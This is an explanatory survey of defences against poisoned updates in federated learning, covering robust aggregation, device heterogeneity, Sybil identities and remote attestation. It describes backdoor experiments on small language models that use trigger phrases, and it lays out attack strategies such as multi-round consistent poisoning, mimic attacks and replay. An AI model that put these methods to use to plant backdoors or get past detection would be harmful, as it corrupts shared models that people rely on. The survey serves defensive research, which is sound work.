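Even if every client kept one identity, the server might not see it often enough to judge it. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, calculate how many updates a server needs from one client to detect a constant malicious push. For a standard statistical test, the number is at least

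(z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / ‖b‖²

where ‖b‖ is the size of the push, σ is the normal variation of updates in the direction of the push, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how many false alarms and missed attackers the server will accept.

If the server accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, which means wrongly flagging one honest client in twenty, and wants to catch 80% of attackers, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. A push half as large as the normal variation then takes 32 updates to detect. A client that takes part in a fifth of all rounds supplies 32 updates in about 160 rounds, but one that takes part in 1% of rounds needs about 3,200. In a network of a million phones with 300 per round, 3,000 rounds would produce fewer than one update per phone on average. These estimates are optimistic for the server because they assume it already knows the direction of the push.

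Behfar and Mortier therefore compare models instead of clients. Their server trains several copies of a model, each with updates from a different random group of clients, and the groups may partly overlap. A copy whose group contains more malicious clients should drift away from the others, so the server measures the distance between the copies' parameters and compares their errors on its own test prompts. When one copy stands out, the server traces the clients that contributed to it and can then isolate them or restore an earlier version of the model.

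They prove that, after one round, the expected squared distance between two copies is proportional to

p(1 − p)‖b‖² + p Vₘ + (1 − p) Vₕ

Here p is the attacker's share, and Vₘ and Vₕ measure how much malicious and honest updates vary. With no attack, the expression is just Vₕ, so an attack increases the distance only if (1 − p)‖b‖² + Vₘ is greater than Vₕ. Behfar and Mortier acknowledge that coordinated attackers can offset part of the effect by sending updates that vary little. Attackers could even reverse the effect, because if all malicious clients send the same update, Vₘ is zero, and a small enough push makes the copies more alike than without an attack.

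The experiments simulated up to 100 clients on one workstation, each fine-tuning a small language model. Honest clients trained on openings written by hand, such as "Once upon a time," and malicious ones added trigger phrases such as "Press the red button to". The main comparison used three copies of the model and ran for 20 rounds. It measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a poisoned case higher than a clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

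With 20% of clients available per round, the multi-model detector scored about 0.75–0.9. A detector based on past updates fell to about 0.55, and a trimmed mean combined with a check on update size reached 0.65–0.7. But for slow drift, in which malicious clients shift the model slightly over many rounds, the multi-model detector scored only about 0.3–0.45, which is worse than guessing. Behfar and Mortier also ran each attack three times with 5% of clients malicious. With three copies, the detector isolated models in one slow-drift run and in no runs of the other two attacks.

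These results support comparing models more than they support this particular detector, which Behfar and Mortier did not fully test against attackers who know how it works. The experiment also does not show that rare participation caused the history-based detector's poor score. Behfar and Mortier used a simplified version that filled in missing rounds by repeating a client's last update, and it scored only 0.55–0.6 even when half the clients were available. Dividing clients among several copies also makes malicious majorities more common, because each copy gets a smaller active set.

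### Larger rounds, clipping and stored updates

The simplest defence against rounds with too few clients is to discard them. Maric and Abbas simulated 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, each with a 3% chance of joining a given round, so a round had six clients on average. With a median as the aggregation rule, the error in the model's parameters stalled at around 0.01, compared with below 0.001 when 30% of clients took part. Discarding every round with fewer than eight clients removed the spikes in error but slowed training, because many rounds were wasted. Saving updates until at least eight had arrived gave the same protection at nearly the original speed.

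Eight is a low minimum. By Maric and Abbas's formula, if 15% of clients are malicious, at least half the clients in a round of exactly eight would be malicious about 2% of the time. Allouah and colleagues' condition would require a larger round. Waiting also gives no protection against attackers who are online more than other clients, and may help them if the server accepts several updates from the same client while it waits. The saved updates go out of date if the model changes in the meantime, although the simulation suggests that short delays may be tolerable.

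A second response is to limit how much harm any one round can do. In Malinovsky and colleagues' method, the server keeps a running estimate of the gradient, and each client sends only the change in its own gradient since the last step. The server clips each change to a limit proportional to how far the model has just moved, so the limit tightens as training settles and the model moves less. This bounds how much a round can change the estimate, even if every client in it is malicious. In the shift-back test, the method reached the right solution with clipping but made no progress without it.

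The guarantee requires the server to run an occasional larger round in which honest clients recompute their gradients on all of their data, and that round must be big enough to keep malicious clients in the minority. Allouah and colleagues object that the error the theory allows can be very large when clients hold many examples. For neural networks, Malinovsky and colleagues suggest a variant that combines clipping with momentum, but they leave its proof to future work. They also leave open what happens when some clients are available more than others.

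A third response is to keep absent clients in the calculation. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026), the server stores the latest momentum from every client. Each round, it replaces the stored values of the clients that took part and shrinks the others slightly, so that old information fades. It then applies a robust rule to all the stored values. If five of 25 registered clients are malicious, the rule always works with five malicious values out of 25, even if every client that took part in the latest round was malicious.

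Otsuka and colleagues tested this with 25 clients, of which 20% were malicious and about 10% took part in each round. They gave the competing methods robust aggregation rules too. On CIFAR-10, methods that used only the current round's clients still collapsed during the first pass through the data. Delayed momentum had the highest final accuracy in most settings, though it did badly with some aggregation rules. The clipping variant from Malinovsky and colleagues usually stayed stable but was less accurate, and it sometimes failed when clients held different kinds of data.

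The proof covers a much weaker attacker than the experiments do. Otsuka and colleagues give an example for a typical rule in which the attacker's share must be below 1/(600(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of clients taking part. At 10% participation, that is about 0.19%, compared with 20% in the tests. They consider the condition mild because the limit does not approach zero as participation falls. They have not tested attacks designed to exploit the stored values.

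Delayed momentum also fits a fixed group of known clients better than an open network. The proof assumes every client takes part in the first round, and the server has to recognise each one when it returns. Storage grows with the number of clients. For Gboard's 1.4-million-parameter model, at four bytes per parameter, the server would need about 5.6 terabytes for a million phones. The server must also see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. If an attacker can keep registering new identities, each one adds another malicious value to the server's storage.

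### When does an unsafe round do damage?

Maric and Abbas distinguish between a round that violates an aggregation rule's conditions and one that harms the model. When malicious clients make up half of a round, the rule's guarantee no longer applies, but the outcome still depends on what they send. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and five malicious clients each send −19. The median is the average of −19 and 0.9, or −9.05. If the server first limits each update's norm to 2, the malicious updates become −2 and the median is −0.55. If the five bad updates instead come from faulty sensors and are all close to 0.8, the median is about 0.85 and the fault does almost no harm.

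Later rounds can also repair some of the damage. In Maric and Abbas's simulation, the malicious share exceeded their threshold of one third in more than a fifth of the thin rounds. The model ended up less accurate but did not collapse. In one of Dorfman and colleagues' tests, the malicious share could reach 72% in individual rounds. Momentum still slightly outperformed their own method in the mildest setting, where few devices misbehaved at once. However, Otsuka and colleagues report collapses, so a model does not always recover. The 80% in the ten-client example is therefore the chance that an attacker gets at least one opportunity, which is higher than the chance that training fails.

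An attacker can also do damage without controlling half of the clients in a round. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) noticed that earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out across rounds. With one fake client for every five genuine ones, the fake clients in one earlier attack reversed the direction of more than 35% of their parameter changes from each round to the next. Xie and colleagues' attack instead picks a random direction for each parameter at the start and pushes that way in every round. If the pushes seem to have no effect, the fake clients make them smaller, in case the server is filtering them out.

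The attack got past eight defences, in many cases reducing the model to guessing, and it needed no knowledge of the defence or of honest clients' data. It still worked when Xie and colleagues varied the fraction of clients taking part in each round. Keeping the share of malicious clients below the breakdown point in every round prevents attacks that need a majority, but not small malicious changes that add up over hundreds of rounds.

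## How do differences between devices help an attacker?

A robust aggregation rule constrains an attacker less when honest updates differ, and devices differ in both data and hardware. Researchers have used proofs and experiments to show how differences in data help attackers, but much of the case about hardware rests on argument alone.

Suppose five honest clients send −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1 for one parameter. The average is 0.2, but the median and Krum both give 1, the same result as if the two clients that sent −1 were left out. Now suppose the fifth client is malicious and copies one of the others that sent 1. The average of the four honest values is 0, but the server receives the same five numbers and again moves the parameter by 1.

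Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, describe a mimic attack, in which malicious clients copy honest updates. The server cannot filter out the copies because they are identical to honest updates. They tested the attack on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them malicious, where each honest client had only one or two of the ten digits. Accuracy was 37.3% with the robust rule Krum and 64.3% with the median, another robust rule, but 92.7% with the plain average. When every client had the same mix of digits, both robust rules stayed above 90%.

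The "A Little Is Enough" attack uses the variation among honest updates more directly. The attacker estimates the average and standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter, then sends the average minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. In the earlier ten-client example, the honest updates average 1.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a malicious update one standard deviation below the average is 0.88, which is harmless. If the standard deviation were 10, the malicious update would be −9.

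*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested a version of this attack on heart-disease records from four hospitals. When the malicious hospital was one standard deviation from the average, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 percentage points under the median but hardly changed under plain averaging.

### Measuring how much honest clients disagree

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe these differences with a measure called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. Let gₖ be the gradient of honest client k, and ḡ the average gradient of all honest clients. The clients satisfy the condition if, for every setting of the model's parameters,

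average of ‖gₖ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²

ḡ is zero at the best model for the honest clients, so G covers the disagreement that remains when training has finished. B covers disagreement that grows with the gradient, so it matters most while the model is still far from its best.

Earlier theory mostly used G alone, which excludes some simple problems. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two honest clients. One client's gradient is θ, and the other's is always 0 because the parameter doesn't affect its loss. The average gradient is θ/2, and the average squared distance of the two gradients from it is θ²/4. This distance grows without limit as θ grows, so no fixed G is large enough. But G = 0 and B = 1 fit exactly, because θ²/4 is the square of the average gradient.

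### How far the breakdown point falls

Allouah and colleagues prove that the breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²), which is one half only if B is zero. The earlier bound on a robust rule's squared error, κ times the spread of the honest updates, helps explain this limit. Far from the best model, that spread may be about B²‖ḡ‖², so if κB² is at least 1, malicious clients may be able to cancel the honest gradient completely. With f malicious clients among n, every rule has a κ of at least f/(n − 2f), so κB² < 1 requires f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

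Even below the breakdown point, no method can guarantee an error smaller than a bound proportional to G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

| B² | Breakdown point | Error factor with 20 attackers among 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/5 | no limit |

To show that a cleverer method couldn't do better, the proof compares two scenarios that look the same to the server. A version with three clients, one of them malicious, contains the main idea. The model again has one parameter, θ:

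- Client 1 has the error ½(θ − z)², so its data favour the value z.
- Client 2 has the error θ²/(2K), where K is a large number. Its data favour 0, but only slightly.
- Client 3 has the error ½θ², so its data strongly favour 0.

If clients 1 and 2 are the honest ones, the best model for them is θ = zK/(K + 1), which is almost z. If clients 2 and 3 are the honest ones, the best model is θ = 0. In both cases the malicious client behaves exactly as an honest client with different data would, so the server receives the same updates. Any value it chooses will be wrong by about z/2 or more in one of the two cases.

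The damage therefore depends on how large z can be. With B² = 1, the dissimilarity condition for clients 1 and 2 becomes z² ≤ 4KG². If G is 1, z can be 20 when K is 100, and 200 when K is 10,000. K has no upper limit, so no method can guarantee any level of accuracy when one client in three is malicious. With B = 0, K must be 1 and z can be at most 2G, so the error is bounded. The full proof replaces clients 1 and 3 with groups of f clients each, and client 2 with the remaining n − 2f.

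This is a worst-case result. Above the breakdown point, some data with a given B will make every method fail, but other data with the same B may not. In one of Allouah and colleagues' tests, seven honest clients each held a single data point and three other clients were malicious, but a small regression model still trained successfully. In another, ten honest clients each held handwritten digits of one class, and four robust rules all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. A B² of 2 would explain that threshold, although the researchers could only estimate G and B roughly.

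Momentum doesn't solve the problem, because averaging each client's gradients over time doesn't remove the differences caused by their data. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error from these differences under the same (G,B) condition, and the bound also applies to training with momentum.

More data per client may help in some problems. In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) calculate G and B for linear regression instead of assuming them. They find that B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each client uses per round. With enough examples, training can therefore tolerate any attacker share below one half. But more data cannot remove the remaining error, which is proportional to κ and to the real differences between clients.

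That result assumes that every client's inputs vary equally in all directions, which gives all clients equally curved error functions. This rules out a client like Client 2 in the example above, whose error function is almost flat. The result also assumes fresh examples in every round, which are hard to get on a phone whose owner types a few messages a day.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

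One response is to make the updates more alike before applying a robust rule. In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. A group with one −1 and one 1 averages 0, so the median is less likely to land on either extreme. Because the groups are random, a client with unusual data also has a chance to influence the result in every round.

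The tests used buckets of two. The no-attack test had 20 clients and used data in which some digits were much rarer than others. The mimic test is the one described above. Among the rules tested, the geometric median picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the result away from a starting guess.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
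|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing also spreads malicious updates. If five of 20 clients are malicious and the server randomly shuffles the clients into ten buckets of two, the five land in different buckets and corrupt half of them in about 52% of rounds. Buckets of two can therefore lower a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter.

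Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids the shuffling. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example where four honest clients send −1, −1, 1 and 1 and a fifth client is malicious, n = 5 and f = 1. If the fifth client sends 10, each honest update becomes 0 and the malicious one becomes 2.75, so the median is 0, which is the honest average. If it sends a copied 1, the mixed values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The median is then 0.5, which is still wrong but closer to the honest average than the median of 1 without mixing.

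*Fixing by Mixing* tested both methods on MNIST with very uneven data, 17 clients and four attackers. The table gives each method's worst result across five attacks. Accuracy without attackers was 98.0%, and random guessing would give about 10%.

| Aggregation rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
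| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing was clearly the better method here, but even its best result is 19 points below training without attackers. The figures also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they record the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and a server under attack might be unable to detect that point and stop there.

The theoretical support for mixing is weaker than the experimental support. The proof in *Fixing by Mixing* shows that mixing changes a rule's κ to at most 8(κ + 1)f/(n − f). Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, point out that this bound is lower than the original κ only if the attacker share is below κ/(8 + 9κ). That limit is always under one ninth, but attackers made up nearly a quarter of the clients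 in the experiment. Mixing also requires the server to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

### What newer methods add

Wang and colleagues try to improve on centred clipping, which did well in the bucketing experiments. They prove that its error grows with the share of attackers and the differences between honest clients, because a clipped update still shifts the estimate as much as the limit allows. Their rule instead ignores any update too far from the current estimate. In one example, ten honest updates lay around the point (0, 0) and nine malicious ones around (10, 10). Clipping drifted away from the honest average even when it started there, but the new rule stayed close to that average.

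The cut-off depends on the share of attackers and the spread of the honest updates. If a fifth of clients are malicious and the current estimate is accurate, the theoretical cut-off is twice the typical distance between an honest update and the average. An honest client three times as far away as usual would then have no influence, while a malicious client just inside the cut-off would count in full. The rule still works if the server always assumes that about half of the clients are malicious, but the same formula then gives a cut-off equal to the typical distance, which would exclude many more honest clients.

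*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds for any data as long as most clients are honest. Its rule returns a result within about 2.4r of the honest average, where r is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every honest update. For the nine honest updates between 0.8 and 1.2, r is 0.2 and the result is off by at most about 0.5. For honest updates between −20 and 20, r is 20 and the guarantee allows an error of up to about 48.

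This does not contradict the breakdown point of 1/(2 + B²). Cambus and colleagues' guarantee limits how far the result can be from the honest average in one round, but that limit may be larger than the honest gradient. An attacker could then reverse the direction of training while staying within the limit.

A larger model can help the defender more. If a model has enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once, all their gradients reach zero at the same point, so G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the best model despite malicious clients, if B and the proportion of malicious clients are small enough. They argue that modern neural networks usually have enough parameters for this. But if two people regularly finish the same sentence in different ways, a shared keyboard model cannot fit both unless it knows who is typing.

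Personalisation deals with that case. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), clients together train the part of a model that turns raw input into features, and each keeps its own final layer. In a keyboard model, the shared part might learn grammar and the final layer a user's favourite phrases. The server applies a robust rule only to the shared part. Toso and colleagues prove that with this setup the lasting error from differences between clients disappears, so the remaining error shrinks with more rounds and data.

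The proof requires one set of features that suits every honest client, and enough data on each client to fit its final layer well. Someone who has typed ten messages may not have enough data. The proof also limits κ, so it does not cover every attacker share up to one half.

### Which honest clients lose influence

Robust rules can exclude people even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues ran a test with rare digits and no attackers. In that test, an accuracy below 90% meant that the robust rule had caused the model to learn only the two or three most common digits.

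Clients lose influence when their updates are furthest from the others, and these clients are not always the smallest. Malkani measured influence in three groups of four to six medical institutions. In the heart-disease data, a Swiss hospital with only 30 patients had about half of its normal influence under the median. But in skin images from six centres, the largest centre lost half of its influence, although it held 53.4% of the images, while the smallest centre's influence rose by more than half. Overall accuracy, averaged equally over the types of skin lesion, fell from 49.6% with the plain average to 44.3% with the median and 23.2% with Krum.

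Even successfully blocking an attacker can lower accuracy, because the model loses any honest data that client would have contributed. Malkani measured this effect separately by comparing each attack with a run in which the attacking institution was absent. When the largest skin-image centre attacked under the median, the missing images lowered accuracy by 7.5 points and the attack itself by only 3.8. These are institutions using simple models, so the figures may not apply to phones. The same comparison would still be useful there, because accuracy can drop after an attack even when the defence works.

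Clients can also misjudge the quality of their own data. In *Empowering Clients* (Talukder, Rana and colleagues, 2025), each device tests the current model on its own data and sits out the round if the error is too high. This saved up to 55% of computation and 30% of communication. In the experiments, 30% of clients had noisy data. These clients usually had higher errors, but a noisy client with only a few classes of data could have a lower error than a clean client with many. The method therefore adjusts each client's error threshold for how varied its data is.

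Talukder and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on clients to follow the instructions, and an attacker has no reason to withdraw. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and 30 honest ones withdraw, the malicious share rises from 10% to 14.3%.

### How hardware makes honest updates differ

Hardware can make updates differ even when the data are the same. Suppose two phones have identical data, for which the best value of one parameter is 10. The parameter starts at 0, and each training step covers half of the remaining distance. The slower phone has time for one step and sends an update of 5, while the faster phone completes four steps and sends 9.375. If the server has no record of how many steps each phone took, it may wrongly flag one of the updates as an outlier.

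Late updates can look even stranger. Suppose the slow phone starts its one step when the parameter is 0, but other clients move the parameter to 9.375 before it replies. The slow phone sends 5, which is 16 times as large as the update of about 0.31 that an up-to-date phone would send. If the server applied the slow phone's update in full, it would push the parameter well past 10.

Some devices save memory or bandwidth by storing numbers less precisely. With 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, rounding changes each entry of an update by up to about 0.004. That is probably too little to hide a sudden attack, but it might hide a slow one. Honest clients' rounding errors tend to cancel out, but malicious clients can all shift a parameter in the same direction. If 10% of clients add 0.004 to a parameter in every round, they shift it by about 0.4 over 1,000 rounds. Rounding differences also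 make it harder for a server to check a client's work by recomputing it.

Very weak devices may train only part of the model, for example half the units in each layer. Their updates omit the other parameters, so the server has to combine updates of different shapes, and fewer clients contribute to some parameters than to others.

A poor sensor affects the data before training starts. Talukder and colleagues consider an attacker who exploits this by tampering with a device's sensor, for instance by shining a light into a camera. The software then runs as intended on false data, and the result may look like it came from a cheap or dirty sensor.

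Talukder and colleagues cite a study by Facebook that found thousands of hardware configurations among users of the company's app. An attacker's ability to hide depends on how much hardware differences alone make honest updates diverge, which that count does not measure.

### Allowances that an attacker can claim

A system that includes weak devices has to make allowances for them, and an attacker can claim the same allowances. The arithmetic below shows how much an attacker could gain in a given design, but not how often real attackers exploit these allowances.

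A client that overstates how much data it has gains influence under plain averaging, and it can also defeat a median that the server weights by data size. If one client has more than half of the total weight, the weighted median is simply that client's update. The largest centre in Malkani's skin-image data had more than half of the weight, so it alone determined the result, even without an attack. When that centre was malicious, accuracy fell by 25.1 points under the weighted median and by 3.8 points under the unweighted one.

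All the institutions in that study reported their true sizes, and Malkani expects false reports to make matters worse. In a round of 300 phones, 299 honest ones with 100 examples each have 29,900 examples in total, so a malicious phone that claims 30,000 would control a weighted median by itself. One remedy is to filter clients without regard to size and then weight only the remaining ones by size. With a trimmed mean of this kind, the largest centre's attack did 3.0 points of damage. A client that overstates its size and survives the filter would still have too much weight in the final average, so the server also needs to cap the size it accepts.

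A server may ask devices how fast they are and give the faster ones more training steps. If it also accepts longer updates from devices that did more work, an attacker can claim to have done the maximum without training at all, then send the longest update allowed. A fixed limit for all devices prevents this, but a limit low enough to restrain attackers may also cut down honest updates from fast phones.

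*Lateness.* Dang and colleagues warn that systems which accept old updates are open to replay, in which an attacker records a genuine update and sends it again later. The honest device's signature would still be valid if it doesn't cover the round number. A malicious client can also wait to see how the model changes before choosing what to send, then blame a slow connection. Some servers reduce the weight of late updates, but in the example above, dividing the late update by five still leaves 1.0, about three times the size of a fresh one.

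A server can compare a late update with others that started from the same version of the model, if it has kept those updates and knows which version the client received. Refusing all late updates is simpler, but it excludes people with slow phones. Waiting for every client is risky because malicious clients can hold up training by not replying, as Dang and colleagues note.

*Partial models.* If only powerful devices train certain parameters, an attacker needs far fewer clients to control those parameters. Suppose a round has 100 clients, five of them malicious, and only ten of the 95 honest clients are powerful enough to train the whole model. If the five malicious clients also claim to be powerful, they make up 5% of the round but a third of the clients training the parameters that weaker devices don't train. With ten malicious clients instead of five, the attacker would hold half. A robust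 rule for such a system has to tolerate the attacker's share of the clients training each part of the model, which can be much larger than its share of the whole round.

### Poor security on weak devices

Dang and colleagues list poor patching, easy physical access, weak hardware protection, theft, and tampering with firmware (the basic software that runs the hardware) among the risks for small connected devices. In factories and on roads, such devices often connect through a gateway that combines their updates before passing them on. An attacker who takes over a gateway serving 50 sensors can falsify all 50 contributions without attacking the sensors themselves.

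The same devices have the least capacity for defence. Secure aggregation and other cryptographic protections add computation and communication, which is a greater burden for a battery-powered sensor than for a mains-powered server. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individual people's data, reduces accuracy more when each device has few examples. Dang and colleagues suggest light checks near the devices and heavier ones at gateways and servers. This reduces the sensors' work but requires more trust in the gateways.

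Devices that are easy to compromise can also be the ones with unusual data. Suppose a network has 1,000 devices, including 100 old cameras with an unpatched flaw, and an attacker takes over 30 of those cameras. The attacker controls 3% of the network but 30% of the old cameras. If only the old cameras watch a certain kind of road junction, the honest updates about such junctions come from 70 cameras whose pictures already differ from the rest of the network's data. A strict filter may discard those updates along with the attacker's, while a loose one lets the attacker supply 30% of the updates used to train the model on those junctions.

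## What can be verified about a remote device, and what cannot?

Besides checking the numbers in an update, a server can try to verify whether a client is a separate device, whether it runs the right software, whether it did the training, and whether its data is true. Each of these needs a different kind of check, and a client may pass one and fail another. For example, a phone in a content farm can be a genuine device that runs genuine software and correctly trains on made-up messages.

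### Is each client a separate device?

Robust aggregation rules count clients, so they protect a model only if the attacker can't add clients at will. The server receives only messages from a client, and one computer can send messages under many names. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network has no practical way to prevent this without a trusted authority to vouch for identities.

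Without an authority to vouch for them, two clients can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something that one machine could not do alone. For example, the server could send each client a different random number and a deadline for finding a second number such that hashing the two together gives a result ending in 20 binary zeros. A hash function turns any data into a short, scrambled fingerprint, so the client has to search by guessing. Solving the puzzle takes about a million guesses, so a machine that can barely solve one in time can't solve two.

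An attacker's machine with ρ times the resources of the weakest device the server wants to admit can pass as ρ devices. By Shen and colleagues' figures, an H100 chip has nearly 43 times the peak speed of an average 2024 phone. If puzzle-solving speed followed the same ratio, a test that the average phone could barely pass would let one H100 pose as 42 phones.

The server must also test all devices at the same time. Otherwise a single machine can solve any number of puzzles one after another, each under a new name. Phones become available at different hours, so the server can't test a network of phones this way.

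Letting clients vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If ten clients must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker with ten identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak device can gain identities if honest clients test newcomers at different times. With 100 honest clients, the device could present a different name to each group of ten and get ten identities accepted.

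Douceur concluded that resource tests work only if all devices have nearly equal resources and the whole network tests them simultaneously. Edge networks meet neither condition. A central authority can stop one attacker from claiming many identities, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that ensuring each person or machine gets only one identity requires a manual or in-person check in practice. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

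Many services use a cheaper substitute, which is to ask for something that costs money, such as a phone number. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when one such resource can support several identities. If a resource costs K and supports m identities, and each identity costs a further c, an attacker who fills every resource pays an average of K/m + c per identity, compared with K + c if each identity needed its own resource. With K = 10, m = 5 and c = 1, an identity costs 3 instead of 11. In one set of Google accounts, 58% of the abusive accounts were linked to phone numbers that each supported five or more accounts.

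A device that can enrol under several identities creates the same problem. Maleki and colleagues show that a low enough limit on identities per resource removes the saving. But to enforce the limit, the server has to recognise a phone number or device it has seen before, which conflicts with anonymous participation.

### An identity gate for hospitals

Governments license hospitals, so hospitals already have an authority that vouches for them. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) used this in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* to restrict who can contribute updates. A licensing board or similar body checks a hospital's documents and signs a digital credential for it. In each round, the hospital records a fingerprint of its update in a blockchain registry that accepts entries only from holders of valid credentials. The server then combines only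 the updates that match a recorded fingerprint.

The experiment divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict which patients died in hospital. The table gives the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. Without an attack, the gate with plain averaging scored 0.874. The attacks began in round 10 of 50.

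| Attack | Median, no gate | Gate and plain average | Gate and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fake hospitals sending the same random update | 0.500 | 0.873 | 0.893 |
| 10 fake hospitals training on flipped labels | 0.186 | 0.873 | not tested |
| Largest real hospital flips its labels | not tested | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| Two largest real hospitals flip their labels | not tested | 0.411 | 0.893 |

The gate rejected all 15,785 entries that fake hospitals tried to record. It was designed to do this, so the result mainly confirms that the software worked. But the gate gave no protection against real hospitals that flipped their labels, and the averages in the table don't show how much the runs differed. With one such hospital, three runs ended at 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480. With two, they ended at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. A model that scores 0.2 usually ranks a survivor above a patient who died.

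Adding the median fixed this because one or two hospitals are a minority of ten. The gate keeps the attacker from creating a majority, and the median limits what a minority can do. Tertulino and colleagues did not test cases where real hospitals coordinate a more careful attack or lie about how much data they have.

They also tested FoolsGold, a defence that needs no identities and reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar. It stopped identical fake hospitals even when they made up 60% of participants. But when five fake hospitals each added their own random noise, the honest hospitals looked more alike than the fake ones, so FoolsGold gave the fake hospitals all of the weight.

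If the body that issues the credentials is careless or corrupt, it may issue them to hospitals that don't exist. The blockchain doesn't prevent this, and ordinary digital certificates checked by the server would keep out fake hospitals just as well. The blockchain's advantage is that every hospital can inspect the record of who was admitted. Nobody issues such credentials to phone owners, so a phone network with anonymous clients can't simply copy the design.

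### How remote attestation checks software

Remote attestation lets a server check a device's software without relying on that software to report on itself. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe a general design from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. A typical version works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the device's hardware and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
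2. When the device starts, code in read-only memory takes a fingerprint of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the operating system, which can do the same for the training app.
3. The server sends the device a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. A protected part of the device, often a trusted execution environment, signs the fingerprints together with the nonce.
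5. The server checks the signature and certificate, then compares the fingerprints with those of approved software. The nonce shows that the device didn't simply resend an old report.

Fingerprints taken at start-up don't cover what happens later. If the training app has a bug, an attacker may be able to take control of it while it runs, even though the installed program still matches its fingerprint. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system built to detect such attacks.

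With Sentinel, the developer adds code to the training program to track each jump between parts of the program and each use of important values, such as the model's weights and gradients. A recorder inside the trusted execution environment logs this activity and signs the log together with the update and the server's nonce. The server can then check that the program followed an expected path and that, for example, the weights changed only through normal training steps.

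In simulations with 100 clients, Zhang and colleagues redirected the training program to malicious code or replaced its results with false ones, both of which Sentinel is designed to detect. Backdoors worked on up to 99.9% of test inputs containing the trigger when the server used Krum, and on none when it used Sentinel. Sentinel makes the dataset read-only after the program has loaded it, so an attacker who corrupts the data beforehand could still evade detection.

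The researchers measured the overhead on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Training took about 9% to 20% longer and used less than 1% more memory. Each log was between 2 and 119 kilobytes, and the server took about 2 to 6 milliseconds to check it. At 6 milliseconds each, checking 10,000 clients one after another would take a minute.

### Where attestation fails

Many sensors are less powerful than a Raspberry Pi, and many older microcontrollers, the small chips that run sensors and appliances, have no trusted execution environment. Birkholz and colleagues note that in a very simple device, such as a Bluetooth speaker, the only real protection for the attestation code might be the device's sturdy case. A server that requires strong hardware protection will lose the data from such devices.

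Attackers can also defeat attestation on devices that support it. Anyone who extracts a signing key from a chip, or copies it in the factory, can sign a false report about what software a device is running. In 2018, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX, a widely used trusted execution environment, by exploiting a flaw in the processor. An attacker may be able to pass the server's nonce to an uncompromised device and return that device's answer, unless the design ties the report to the device that sends the update. Software can also change just after the device signs its report.

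A valid report may show only that the device is a genuine product of a certain manufacturer, not which device it is. Some privacy-preserving schemes hide which device in a large group signed the report. The server may then be able to verify that two reports came from genuine phones but not whether they came from the same phone, so it can't use the reports to count clients.

### Checking a computation by repeating it

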